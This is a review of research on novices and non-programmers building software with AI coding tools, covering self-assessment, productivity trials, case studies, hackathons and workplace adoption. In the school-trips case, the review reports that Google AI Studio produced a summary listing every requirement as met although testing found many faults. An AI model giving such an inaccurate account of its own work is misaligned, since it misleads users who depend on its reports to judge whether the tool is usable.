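The 32 beginners in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* had each finished one programming course. In each of five tasks, they read a description of a small program and predicted what it should produce from three inputs. They then read code a model had written for the task and predicted what the code would actually produce. Half the programs were faulty. The students predicted all three outputs correctly in only 52 of 160 attempts (32.5%).

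Students who did worse felt less successful and found the work more mentally demanding. The researchers measured both relationships with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings across every pair of students and is 0 if the rankings are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Leaving out the minus signs, tau was 0.42 for feeling successful and 0.39 for mental demand. Ignoring ties, 0.42 means that the student who did worse also felt less successful in about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

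After each task, the students saw the correct outputs, with their own mistakes in a different colour. This helped them judge their success, which they rated only at the end. People who build an application for themselves don't get this feedback, so their ratings probably show less accurately who did better.

Jacobs, Kempf and Kiesler (2025), in *That's Not the Feedback I Need!*, observed 11 students writing Python programs in a tutoring tool. The AI only commented on their code. The tool tested each program and showed the result as points. The five students with programming experience solved 4.2 of the six tasks on average and rated the difficulty at about 4 out of 10. The six with little or no experience solved 1.8 and rated it at 7.

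The difficulty ratings followed the number of tasks solved only when comparing the two groups, not within them. Five of the six beginners solved two tasks, which leaves too little variation to rank them meaningfully. The sixth solved only one and gave the lowest difficulty rating of the six. Two of the experienced students solved five tasks each, but one rated the difficulty 1 and the other 5.

The same six beginners rated the AI's feedback 8.9 out of 10 for helpfulness on average, although they solved fewer than a third of the tasks. In an older experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, programmers preferred GitHub Copilot to ordinary autocomplete even though they failed more tasks with it because of incorrect code, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). So people may prefer a tool they do worse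 with, even if their self-ratings can show who did better than others.

People's broad ratings of their own skill are less accurate than their ratings of a particular piece of work. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students used a language model for a science task, and their general ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how well they managed the model nor how well they did in the end. Weber's question about AI competence is similarly general, but the one about the working form at least concerns a product the student had just used.

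### Whether the average rating is right

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, gave 76 people 25 minutes to do a practical programming task. Most came from university software engineering courses, and three quarters had done an internship or worked in industry. One group had to write a Python program to manage projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The other had to build a database in Java and use it to answer business questions.

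The researchers counted a step as completed if the participant carried out the required actions, and as correct only if the result worked as it should. The table combines the two tasks. The shares of correct steps are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | With AI (62) | Without AI (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every step | 32 | 0 |
| Got every step correct | 10 | 0 |
| Average share of steps correct | 44% | 7% |
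| Average rating of own success | 4.11 | 1.86 |
| Average satisfaction with the solution | 3.06 | 1.57 |
| Average confidence about similar problems | 3.34 | 2.07 |

Only ten of the 76 people (13%) had a fully correct solution. Those who used AI got more right and also rated themselves higher, so the ratings ranked the two groups correctly. The difference between the groups doesn't measure the effect of AI, because Wu and colleagues put people who rarely or never programmed with AI in the group without it.

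The AI users rated their success near the middle of a scale that apparently ran from 1 to 7. That rating is fair given that they got 44% of the steps right, but it seems high given that 16% of them got everything right, which is the figure that matters to someone who needs the finished tool.

Of the 32 people who completed every step, 22 made at least one mistake. Many of these 22 could honestly have answered yes to Weber's question about success.

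People can also overrate themselves when they use AI for tasks other than coding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved reasoning problems with an AI assistant. The assistant raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

People don't always overestimate their success. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test, and on average they predicted too low. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and people who had used only an AI assistant underestimated theirs by 0.53, though chance could explain the differences between the groups. Predicting a test score is a different judgement from rating work that an assistant has helped to produce, so this doesn't contradict the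 result of Fernandes and colleagues. But because the error can go in either direction, subtracting a standard amount from a self-reported success rate won't reliably correct it.

### Estimates of time saved

The best-known case of people misjudging how well they did concerns speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task.

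Developers in one trial expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They misjudged the effect even though they had recorded their time on each task. To estimate a saving, people have to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI, which they can't observe.

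The slowdown in METR's first trial is out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

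METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

Developers who say that AI makes them faster are therefore probably right today, but the size of the gain is still doubtful. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could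 see the published work of two, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

METR knows of only one study, the trial with 16 developers, that has compared self-estimates with measured effects for the same people and the same outcome. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is a warning that self-estimates can be far off, but a single trial is a poor basis for correcting other people's estimates.

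The trial also measured time, not whether the software worked. Other developers reviewed most of the code before it went into the projects, so errors were rare. Non-programmers often can't sensibly judge how AI affected the time they took, because they would never have built the application without it.

### Finishing more and understanding less

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, analysed the results of 54 computer science students, after dropping five who failed attention checks. The students had an average of 5.4 years of coding experience. Each had up to 50 minutes to build a website with a variant of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn.

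The researchers randomly gave half of the participants an agent that edited the code directly. The others got a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

Students who used the agent met more of the requirements for their first website and finished sooner, but they did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a certain part was for. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users did not do much better at this, even though they started from better code, and they did worse than other students whose first websites were equally good.

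The students largely judged correctly how well they understood their code and could extend it. Agent users reported weaker understanding than chatbot users, and students who rated themselves higher on either measure tended to score higher on the corresponding test. This is good evidence that self-ratings reflected how the students ranked, but they were programmers judging something they had practiced for years. Most still preferred to have the agent available for new tasks.

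Among students who used agents, knowledge of web programming predicted how well they understood the code but not the quality of their first website. If this is also true of non-programmers, a person can truthfully report success and still be unable to maintain what they built.

Agent users did about as well as chatbot users on one type of question, which asked how the website would behave if a particular line of code changed. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. A non-programmer would most need to know how the website behaves.

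Some agent users who could have read the code said they felt no need to review the changes because they could see a preview of the website.

### What people who cannot read code can judge

None of these coding studies included complete non-programmers. The participants in the METR trial, the experiment by Wu and colleagues and the website study were programmers. The closest to non-programmers were the 32 beginners who had taken one course and the six inexperienced students in the tutoring tool study, all of whom were learning to write code.

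The evidence on ranking probably applies in part to non-programmers. The students who ranked themselves fairly well had correct answers or test points to go by, or years of experience. Non-programmers mostly have to go by what they see on the screen, which is enough to recognise a form that won't open or a button that does nothing. People who report failure, as nine of Weber's students did, are therefore probably right, but reports of success are less reliable.

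People's ratings of their own success are likely to be less accurate if they can't read code. In a study of 32 beginners, 29 predicted at least once that faulty code would produce the described result, even though the researchers had told them that the code might contain bugs and that the aim was to find them. Only three students said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work as described. The researchers call this automation bias, a tendency to trust what a machine produces. Someone who can't follow the code at all has even less basis for questioning it.

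The same paper describes a study by Prather and colleagues, in which 20 of 21 beginners finished a programming task with AI. Those who had struggled overrated their own ability to solve problems, which Prather and colleagues call an "illusion of competence". A ranking based on completion alone would also miss the difference between the students who had coped and those who had not.

The survey by Fawzy and colleagues suggested that knowing about the problem in general doesn't solve it. Even the non-developers surveyed gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 to a statement that AI-generated code can look correct but behave incorrectly.

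### Why a running program is weak evidence of a correct one

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' reports, calls the usual way of checking "run-and-see validation". People run the program and, if it runs, assume it is correct. The review lists this alongside skipping tests altogether and asking the AI to check its own work.

Running a program is a good way to find obvious faults, such as a crash, a blank page or a missing question. To find other faults, the person has to already know the right answer, create an unusual situation, or use the program in a way its builder never would.

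| Fault | What the builder sees | A check that needs no code |
|---|---|---|
| The submit button does nothing | No reaction | Press the button |
| A sales report counts refunded orders | A plausible total | Add up a few orders by hand, including a refund |
| Two answers sent at the same moment overwrite each other | Every test answer arrives | Have several people submit at once, then count the rows |
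| Any client can open any other client's record | The builder's own record opens normally | Log in as a second client and open the first client's page |

Wrong data is hard to spot because a wrong number looks just like a right one. The management consultants, for example, left duplicates in their files.

Records can disappear without any visible error. Suppose a form shows "Thank you" as soon as someone presses the button, without checking that the spreadsheet has stored the answer. If the connection fails, the respondent still sees the message, but the answer is missing from the spreadsheet. The owner can notice the loss only by comparing the number of rows with the number of people who answered, which nobody knows in an open survey.

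Weak security is the hardest flaw to notice because the application works for everyone who uses it as intended. If the address of a client's page ends in 57, a visitor may change the number to 58 and read someone else's details. The builder could use the application every day for a year without discovering this.

The evidence on whether AI made security weaknesses more common is mixed. In the earlier experiments that Robbes and colleagues review, two teams found little or no difference in security between code written with and without AI, and a third found that AI-assisted code was less secure. All of these experiments used early coding assistants.

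Repeating the same kind of test helps less than people might expect. If a fault destroyed 26% of answers at random, a builder who submitted ten test answers would still see all of them arrive about 5% of the time. Ten clean tests therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only faults that affect more than about a quarter of answers. Ruling out faults that affect more than 3% takes about 100 clean tests. These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use, but one person typing short answers on one laptop differs greatly from 200 customers using their phones.

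A current coding agent can write and run many of these checks, and a user who asks for them will probably catch more faults than one who only tries the program by hand. But the agent relies on the user's request to judge what a correct result is. If the user never mentioned refunds, the agent may count them as sales in both the report and the test, and the test will pass. The user can prevent this without reading any code by giving the agent a few real orders and the total they should produce.

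## Observed projects and case reports

Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, after which the researchers scored what the participants had made. Someone who builds a tool for real use still has to test it, change it as needs change, and get other people to use it. The evidence on these later stages comes mainly from accounts of single projects and from hackathons.

### A school-trips application in Romanian

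*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an application for managing school trips. Cristina Mancas teaches primary school pupils in Bucharest and has no background in software development. Christian Mancas, a university database specialist, had built all her previous applications. This time she used Google AI Studio, a browser tool that turns a description into a running application, for the last project of an online course on AI.

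She wrote most of the specification herself, in Romanian. It listed what the application should store, such as schools, classes, pupils, trips and payments, and set rules, such as that a class has 10 to 27 pupils and only its own pupils can join its trips. It also described the reports she wanted and how the menus should nest. She asked for an application in Microsoft Access, a database program she knew well as a user. Christian Mancas added four technical requirements, including one that stops a record from referring to another record that doesn't exist. Few people with a first idea for an application would write anything so complete, so the case shows what a non-programmer can get with a very good description and some expert help.

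Google AI Studio produced the application in about seven minutes, along with a summary that listed every requirement as met. The two then spent more than 24 working hours testing it. She tried out the functions, while he checked the database design and the queries. Much of it worked. The Romanian was excellent, the sample data included real schools and sights, and the list for enrolling pupils offered only those who were old enough and had no class that year. But they also found many faults:

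- The calendar for choosing a birth date blocked dates before 2013, but typing a date by hand got around the rule, even for a date in the future.
- A pupil's age stayed the same after a tester changed the birth date.
- In two summaries, the column headings sat one place to the left of the data.
- The query for unpaid fees listed every pupil on every trip, including those who had paid.
- Most lists appeared in no particular order.
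- The application only looked like Access. It ran on the web, and its owners couldn't download it or edit its queries.

Other faults came from gaps in the specification. It had no rule against a class booking the same trip twice on the same day. The two had left this rule out on purpose to see whether the tool would add it, and it didn't. The specification also didn't require trips to fall within the school year, and one report listed a visit to a monastery in the year 1.

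Mancas and Mancas also intended to describe the corrections, but the case ends before any were made, with a first version online that has known faults. They planned to send their list of faults to Google AI Studio and describe the new version in a later paper. Nobody knows yet how many of the faults a round of prompts would fix, or how many new ones it would cause. Mancas and Mancas conclude that the code enforces all the requested rules, but the test with the birth dates contradicts this.

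For comparison, Christian Mancas built an Access version by hand from the same specification in about four hours. The AI-built version took seven minutes, but testing took far longer than either build, so the build times alone don't show how much time was saved. Testing for a publication is probably more thorough than most teachers would do, and a hand-built version needs testing too. A fair comparison would count the hours until each version was good enough to use, which the two researchers did not measure.

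### Failures that appear after a change

The school-trips application never reached a second version, but *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) examined applications that did. Three systems (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable) each built the same four applications: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. In four scripted stages, the prompts asked for a working version, a new feature, a reorganisation of the application and a change to an existing feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected before any code existed, then checked every stage by hand.

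They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. They sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Display not connected to the right data | Clicking a small picture in the gallery opened a different one | All three systems |
| Earlier rule lost after a change | Tasks could jump from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier prompt had forbidden | All three systems |
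| Working feature broken by a change | Task cards stopped showing their status after the board became a whiteboard | All three systems |
| Promised function missing | Dropping a card on the archive area did nothing, although the label invited it | Claude and DeepSeek |
| Data not saved properly | The speaker list and schedule vanished when the page reloaded | Lovable |

Lost rules are especially hard for a user to notice. In the speaker scheduler, each speaker could have only one slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot, and all three systems stopped enforcing the first rule, although the two rules don't conflict. A user who tries the new feature sees two speakers in one slot and has no reason to try booking the same speaker twice. The best way to catch lost rules without code is probably to keep a list of every rule and test them all after each change. The list grows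 with the application, so each change takes longer to check.

These 23 failures don't give a failure rate. The study covered only 12 builds, and the prompts were fixed in advance, so nobody asked for repairs, as a user who noticed a fault would. The best current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people who use a tool for a year may ask for far more than three changes.

Vir and colleagues used what they learned to design FlowCheck. The user clicks on parts of the running application to state a rule, for instance that pressing "Apply" must change the total in the shopping cart. FlowCheck then searches the code for ways in which the rule could fail. It caught all 30 faults that the researchers planted in four other applications, while asking a language model to find the bugs caught at most 26. However, every planted fault broke a rule that the researchers had already written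 for FlowCheck, so the perfect score overstates how well it finds bugs. FlowCheck's rules could fully cover only 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally.

The language models sometimes detected a planted fault but classified it as intended. One, for example, flagged that some products lacked the quantity limit that another had, but labelled the difference as probably deliberate. FlowCheck avoids such guesses by having the user state what the application should do, but Vir and colleagues have not yet run their planned user study, so it is unknown whether non-programmers would think of the right rules.

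There is little evidence on longer periods, and it is mostly unfavourable. A literature review by Siddeeq and colleagues found 19 empirical sources of reasonable quality that reported whether AI-written code was harder or easier to maintain in the long run. Fifteen reported that it was harder and two that it was easier. Of all 39 sources that discussed the question, only 11 included measurements, and 17 offered neither data nor first-hand impressions. Many of these sources are about professional developers, who can at least clean up the code themselves.

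### Hackathons

*Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day hackathon held at a Brazilian public university to study how novices respond to vibe coding. More than 100 people registered for 50 places, and 31 came. They formed nine teams, four of which mixed computing students with students of other subjects. The teams had about five hours to build their ideas before presenting them to judges.

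Twenty-seven of the 31 students completed the exit survey. One called their team's application completely functional, 18 mostly functional, six partially functional and two not functional. Twenty-two reported some bugs, two severe bugs and three no bugs. Gama and colleagues conclude that nearly all the teams built a functional prototype, but they did not count the teams that finished or test the applications. The 27 answers describe at most nine applications, and the eight students who answered "partially functional" or "not functional" could have come from anywhere between two and eight teams.

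The results also provide little evidence about people without any training. Only four of the 27 studied something other than computing, and the teams with only computing students fixed bugs in the code by hand. Gama and colleagues write that non-programmers sometimes matched programmers, but they give no measurements to support this.

The interviews give more detail on how the work went. Lovable limited free users' requests, and one team had only ten, so students polished their prompts in ChatGPT first. One student estimated that a single prompt had produced about 80% of the solution. Others got stuck on connecting the screens or on parts that worked only some of the time. One of the ten interviewees, a student of language and literature, built a website by herself after the event.

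Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Code for All*) set stricter rules for their month-long online hackathon, which was open to everyone from complete beginners to experienced developers. Participants could not edit any code by hand and had to submit their full chat histories with the finished project. Everyone therefore had to fix bugs by prompting, which is much closer to the position of non-programmers. In the easiest of the three tracks, participants had to build a page with working buttons or forms, with a suggested time of two hours. In the hardest, they had to build a web application ready for real users, with a suggested time of 72 hours.

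In total, 229 people in 184 teams signed up, but not all submitted a project. Calculating a completion rate requires knowing what happened to the rest. Some presumably never started, while others may have worked for days and given up. Those who gave up would be the most useful to study, but people who submit nothing leave no chat history.

### Clinicians who build their own tools

Clinicians are probably the best-documented group of people building software for their own work, since many of them already publish papers. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools for eye care. Some patients need injections into the eye every four to 16 weeks, and the doctor chooses the next date by counting the weeks since the last injection. A calculator that shows the interval between two dates took less than 15 minutes to build. The paper estimates that it saves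 about 30 seconds per patient, so it would save as much time as it took to build after about 30 patients. The task suits AI very well because one person uses the tool, it stores no patient data, and anyone can check the answer against a calendar.

The second tool, Cataract Calendar, makes a printable schedule of eye drops for patients after surgery. Its makers built the prototype in Lovable, and it won an innovation hackathon that a hospital launched in 2024. By the 2026 review, they had collected comments from patients but had not yet piloted the tool in clinics. They were also moving it to a subscription-based no-code platform, although Weber had suggested that AI coding might replace such platforms.

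Ong and colleagues propose three tiers of checking, depending on who will use a tool. For a personal tool that doesn't touch patient data or clinical decisions, the builder's own tests are enough. For a tool used by a department, a second person should review the logic and a named person should maintain it. Tools for patients, or ones that could directly affect treatment, need formal validation and approval from the institution, and Ong and colleagues strongly recommend help from a professional developer. The calculator is in the first tier and Cataract Calendar is moving from the second to the third. This difference in tier explains much of the difference in how long they took to reach use.

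Others have published similar successes. In Pursuit's *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*, a family doctor describes building ten applications without writing code. One checks whether a doctor's plan for a patient fits the guidelines, which would probably put it in the third tier. *Simulator development using natural language* presents a training simulator that clinicians built by describing it. In *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, a physicist specified software to track the radioactive seeds used in cancer treatment, reviewed the AI's plans and validated the results.

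*The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) cites further cases, including a platform for analysing protein data that a researcher built with four prompts in under ten minutes for less than two dollars.

Some of these builders can program. Ong and colleagues describe themselves as having a range of programming expertise, and someone read through the calculator's code before anyone used it. A complete beginner would have had to rely on the calendar instead.

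### What published cases leave out

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can be done and can show other people how to do it. Another teacher could copy Cristina Mancas's specification almost line by line and would know which faults to look for. But published cases can't show how often people succeed. Ten published tools could be the result of 12 attempts or 12,000, because a doctor whose calculator never worked has little to write about and a journal has little reason to publish the failure.

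In *$2,800, 21 repos, 24 stars*, the blogger evestel looks back on a year of building health projects with AI. Evestel calls them "sophisticated proof-of-concepts" and reports that none had gained any users. The work that reached the most people was an article. If evestel had been surveyed only on whether the projects worked, the answers might well have been mostly yes.

Harm is also likely to go unrecorded. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi found no published incident involving a vibe-coded clinical tool in the academic literature or in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reported problems with medical devices. They think this is because the practice is too new. It is also possible that nobody would report a fault in a private tool that was never registered as a device.

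An audit of many applications gives a much better idea of how common a fault is than individual cases do. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite an audit of 1,645 applications built on one vibe-coding platform, which found that roughly 10% leaked personal information. A database setting that limits which records each user can read was switched off in about 70%. The audit leaves out people who gave up before producing an application.

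In much of the wider literature, people describe their own projects. Of the 266 sources in the review by Siddeeq and colleagues, 56 are first-hand accounts with no study design, and none of those 56 was peer-reviewed. Of the sources that the review classified by audience, 78% address novices or non-programmers, but the review reports no finding on how novices and experts differ.

Gama and colleagues summarise a study by Geng and colleagues, who observed computing students at different levels. They found that less experienced students wrote vaguer prompts, while advanced students read and changed the code more often.

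Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call for a census of clinical vibe coding to replace "scattered case reports". They also suggest that clinicians who propose a tool fill in a short form about its risks, so that a committee can decide what checks the tool needs. A hospital that kept these forms could count a year later how many of the proposed tools were in use, had been dropped or had never worked.

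## Stated willingness and actual use at work

Twenty-eight of the 33 students in Kempten who answered Weber's questionnaire would recommend that companies offer AI-assisted end-user coding, but only 16 gave a clear yes to using it themselves. The students answered within about a week, so the questionnaire could not measure which tools people still use after a year.

### Recommending, "maybe" and "yes"

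At least 12 of the 28 students who recommended the approach did not clearly say they would use it themselves. The two answers are consistent, because someone who recommends that companies offer a tool is giving an opinion about a policy whose burden would fall on other people. People can also recommend an approach that didn't work for them, as at least four of the 28 did.

These students were predicting their own behaviour when they said "yes" to personal use. Whether they would do so depended on finding a job with a suitable task and an employer that allows the tool, and they could know little about either.

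Students who answered "maybe" may have meant different things. One may expect to use the approach if the right task comes up, another may be waiting for better tools, and a third may mean no but be too polite to say so to a lecturer. Weber concludes that nearly all participants were willing, but this counts all 15 "maybe" answers as willing. A company that bought licences based on that conclusion would buy about twice as many as the 16 clear yeses justify.

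Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, asked households for their chance of buying a car on an 11-point scale, and the answers predicted purchases better than the usual question about buying plans. A finer scale like this would have helped Weber, who could have asked each student how likely they were to build a tool this way for their own use in the next three months, and then checked whether they did.

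### The technology acceptance model

Researchers often explain the uptake of workplace software with the technology acceptance model. Davis (1989) developed its two main measures in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) tested the full model in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*. In this model, a system that seems easier to use also seems more useful, both beliefs shape the intention to use it, and intention leads to use.

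Davis tested the measures on 112 IBM employees and 40 business students. Among the employees, usefulness correlated with reported use at 0.63 and ease of use at 0.45. The students, who had only briefly tried the software, predicted their future use, and the correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.59. So people's opinions of a tool matched their predicted use better than their reported use, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

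Weber did not use this model, but the Kempten questionnaire partly covers it. The question about effort is close to ease of use, and the question about personal use measures intention. No question covered whether the approach would be useful in a particular job, and Davis found usefulness to matter more than ease of use. Students who don't yet have the job can hardly judge how useful the approach would be in it, which may explain many of the 15 "maybe" answers.

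### How well intention predicts behaviour

Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw gave 107 business students a one-hour introduction to a word processor and asked whether they intended to use it. Their answers correlated with reported use 14 weeks later at 0.35, so intention accounted for about 12% of the variation in reported use. Intention measured again at the end of the 14 weeks correlated with use at 0.63. The Kempten students' situation was much closer to that of the business students just after the introduction.

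Many later studies of the Technology Acceptance Model never measured actual use. In *Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?*, Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010) reviewed 79 studies that did. They concluded that intention to use a technology is likely to correlate with actual use, but that perceived usefulness and ease of use are less likely to.

Psychologists have measured the link between intention and behaviour across many kinds of behaviour. *Intention–Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) combined earlier reviews covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53, so intention accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Correlations can overstate the influence of intention, because people who already do something also intend to do it. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore covered only experiments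 that changed people's intentions. Across 47 tests, intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36.

Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who say yes and then don't act. In the health studies that Sheeran broke down this way, about 47% of those who intended to act did not, while only about 7% of those who didn't intend to act did. At those rates, eight or nine of the 16 students who said yes would use the approach. Nobody knows what rate to assume for the 15 who said "maybe".

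These rates come from choices that people largely make for themselves, such as exercise and cancer screening. At work, an employer can block or require a tool regardless of what employees want, so actual use could be well below stated willingness or above it.

Hypothetical questions widen the gap further. *Vibe Coding Statistics*, from the consumer website All About Cookies, reports that 59% of Americans have an idea for an app, tool or website, and that 80% of those would build it if technical skills weren't an obstacle. That would be nearly half the population, yet very few have built one, and the question assumes the main obstacle is already gone.

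### Two surveys by companies that sell the tools

Zapier's May 2026 survey looks like better evidence, because it included only US workers who had personally built or deployed a functional tool for work using AI coding tools in the past 12 months. The survey firm Centiment collected 818 responses. Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming background*, reports the results for Zapier, which sells software that connects AI tools to business applications.

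About 278 of the 818 had no formal programming background, which Zapier defined as no college coursework in programming and no job as a developer or engineer. The table gives their main answers.

| Answer | Share | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to continue using AI tools in the next one to two years | 67% | Whether they will build software or only use a chatbot |
| Most or all of their tools are still in use | 54% | How old the tools are and how many people use them |
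| Shipped four or more tools in the last year | 49% | How small a "tool" can be |
| Build for customers or the public | 56% | Whether anyone else checked the work |
| Ran into a major challenge | 92% | Whether they solved it |

Among people who had already built a working tool, 67% said they planned to carry on. If half of the non-technical workers who try never get a working tool, those who planned to carry on make up only about a third of everyone who tried. For a random sample of 278 people, the confidence interval around the 67% would be about 61% to 72%, but this sample wasn't random, and Zapier did not weight the answers to match the workforce.

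The screening also seems to have selected fairly technical people. Its question named Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as examples, and 40% of the respondents without a programming background used dedicated AI coding software such as Cursor. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, one of 54 non-developers used such software, and only 27.8% of them vibe coded for work. Someone who taught themselves to write scripts ten years ago would count as non-technical under Zapier's definition.

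Retool, which sells a platform for building internal business applications, surveyed 1,128 of its own builders in July 2025. McKeon, in *The building revolution*, reports that 65% of them were not software engineers. This group includes data analysts, IT administrators and product managers, some of whom can certainly code. Because everyone surveyed already built with Retool, the figure doesn't show what share of a company's non-engineers build anything.

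The report's figures on independence also depend on the question. According to the report, 48% of non-engineers can build without waiting for engineers, while 80% of all builders can get from a problem to a solution without further support. Even if every engineer in the sample was part of that 80%, at least 69% of the non-engineers must have been too, so the two similar questions give shares at least 20 points apart.

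McKeon also reports that 40% of the builders had general encouragement to use AI and another 26% had specific productivity targets. Some of the use that vendors count is therefore compliance. An employee with a target to meet may build a tool without wanting to, and a model based on personal intention explains such use poorly.

### Independent surveys of AI use at work

Official statistics cover people who never tried AI as well as those who did. In March 2026, 55% of US workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). But 30% of those users had not used it in the last week, so about 39% of all workers had. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* mistakenly describes the 55% who have ever used AI on the job as people who "use AI on the job".

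Most of this use was ordinary office work. The most common use was searching for information (37%), and 12% used AI for customer support. A smaller share used it to write code. That share includes professional developers, so the share of non-programmers who build software at work must be even smaller, though the survey doesn't report it.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) avoid vague questions about AI use by showing workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asking which they regularly do, then which they used AI for. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the results, which has the same title (2026), describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are ones for which at least half of workers use it.

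### What usage logs record

Usage logs don't depend on people's memories or stated intentions. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the others were its paid contractors. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, 17.3% of those on business accounts had used Codex at least once, compared with fewer than 1% of those on personal accounts.

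OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex in organisations rose 189-fold from August 2025. The published chart sets every starting number to 1, so the growth could have started from 100 people or from 10,000.

"Non-developer" also has an unusual meaning here. An automatic classifier labels each request by its content, and each user gets the label most of their recent requests received. An accountant who uses Codex mainly to build an application would probably count as a developer, and a programmer who uses it mainly to draft memos would not. The 189-fold rise therefore leaves out many of the people Weber's study was about.

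The figures by job title are more relevant here, though they cover only firms where OpenAI had good data on titles. In these firms, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's AI output and 1.9% of the average legal worker's. It still produced 17.6% of all AI output in legal jobs, because the few people in those jobs who used it used it heavily. Many users in sales, marketing and recruiting had Codex produce documents, so non-developers often use agents for tasks other than building software.

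Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to infer users' occupations from about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, based on clues such as file names. Coding itself did not count as a clue, so a lawyer who builds a script to check contracts counts as a lawyer. Among sessions that produced code, 29% of those by people outside software jobs ended in "verified success", compared with 34% of those by people in software jobs. Verification required hard evidence in the session, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation.

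That small gap is the best large-scale evidence that people in other occupations use coding agents with some success. It doesn't show that untrained people do as well as trained ones, since a physicist or a financial analyst may have programmed for years. The classifier could not infer an occupation in about 30% of sessions. People who found the agent useless probably left few sessions to analyse.

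Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. When a session ran into trouble, users who seemed new to the subject gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. This fits the idea that an office worker with a clear problem is more likely to succeed than a student with an invented one.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone later uses the code. An employer could find out by giving the tools to a randomly chosen half of a department, recording what everyone says they intend to do, and checking after six months which tools people still open.

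### What an employer has to weigh

Weber asked the students what companies should provide, and they mostly named training and a platform. The questionnaire did not ask about the company's costs and risks, which students have little reason to think about.

Most useful office tools need company data, such as customer records or pay. McKeon gives the example of a marketing manager who prompts an AI tool for a dashboard of commissions and gets a working prototype in minutes. The prompt didn't mention who may see what, so every partner can see everyone else's earnings. The manager may never notice, because a manager expects to see all the rows. A server rule that returns only the logged-in user's rows would fix this.

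**Security.** Mistakes can harm people other than the builder, since 56% of Zapier's non-technical builders made things for customers or the public. Security and privacy worries were their second most common problem, at 37%, just behind bugs at 38%. In the audit of 1,645 vibe-coded applications, about one in ten leaked personal information, which suggests that some builders don't recognise security problems.

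The script that stores answers from the Kempten survey form runs under the builder's own Google account. If the builder leaves and the company deletes that account, the form will probably stop recording answers, and respondents may not see any error.

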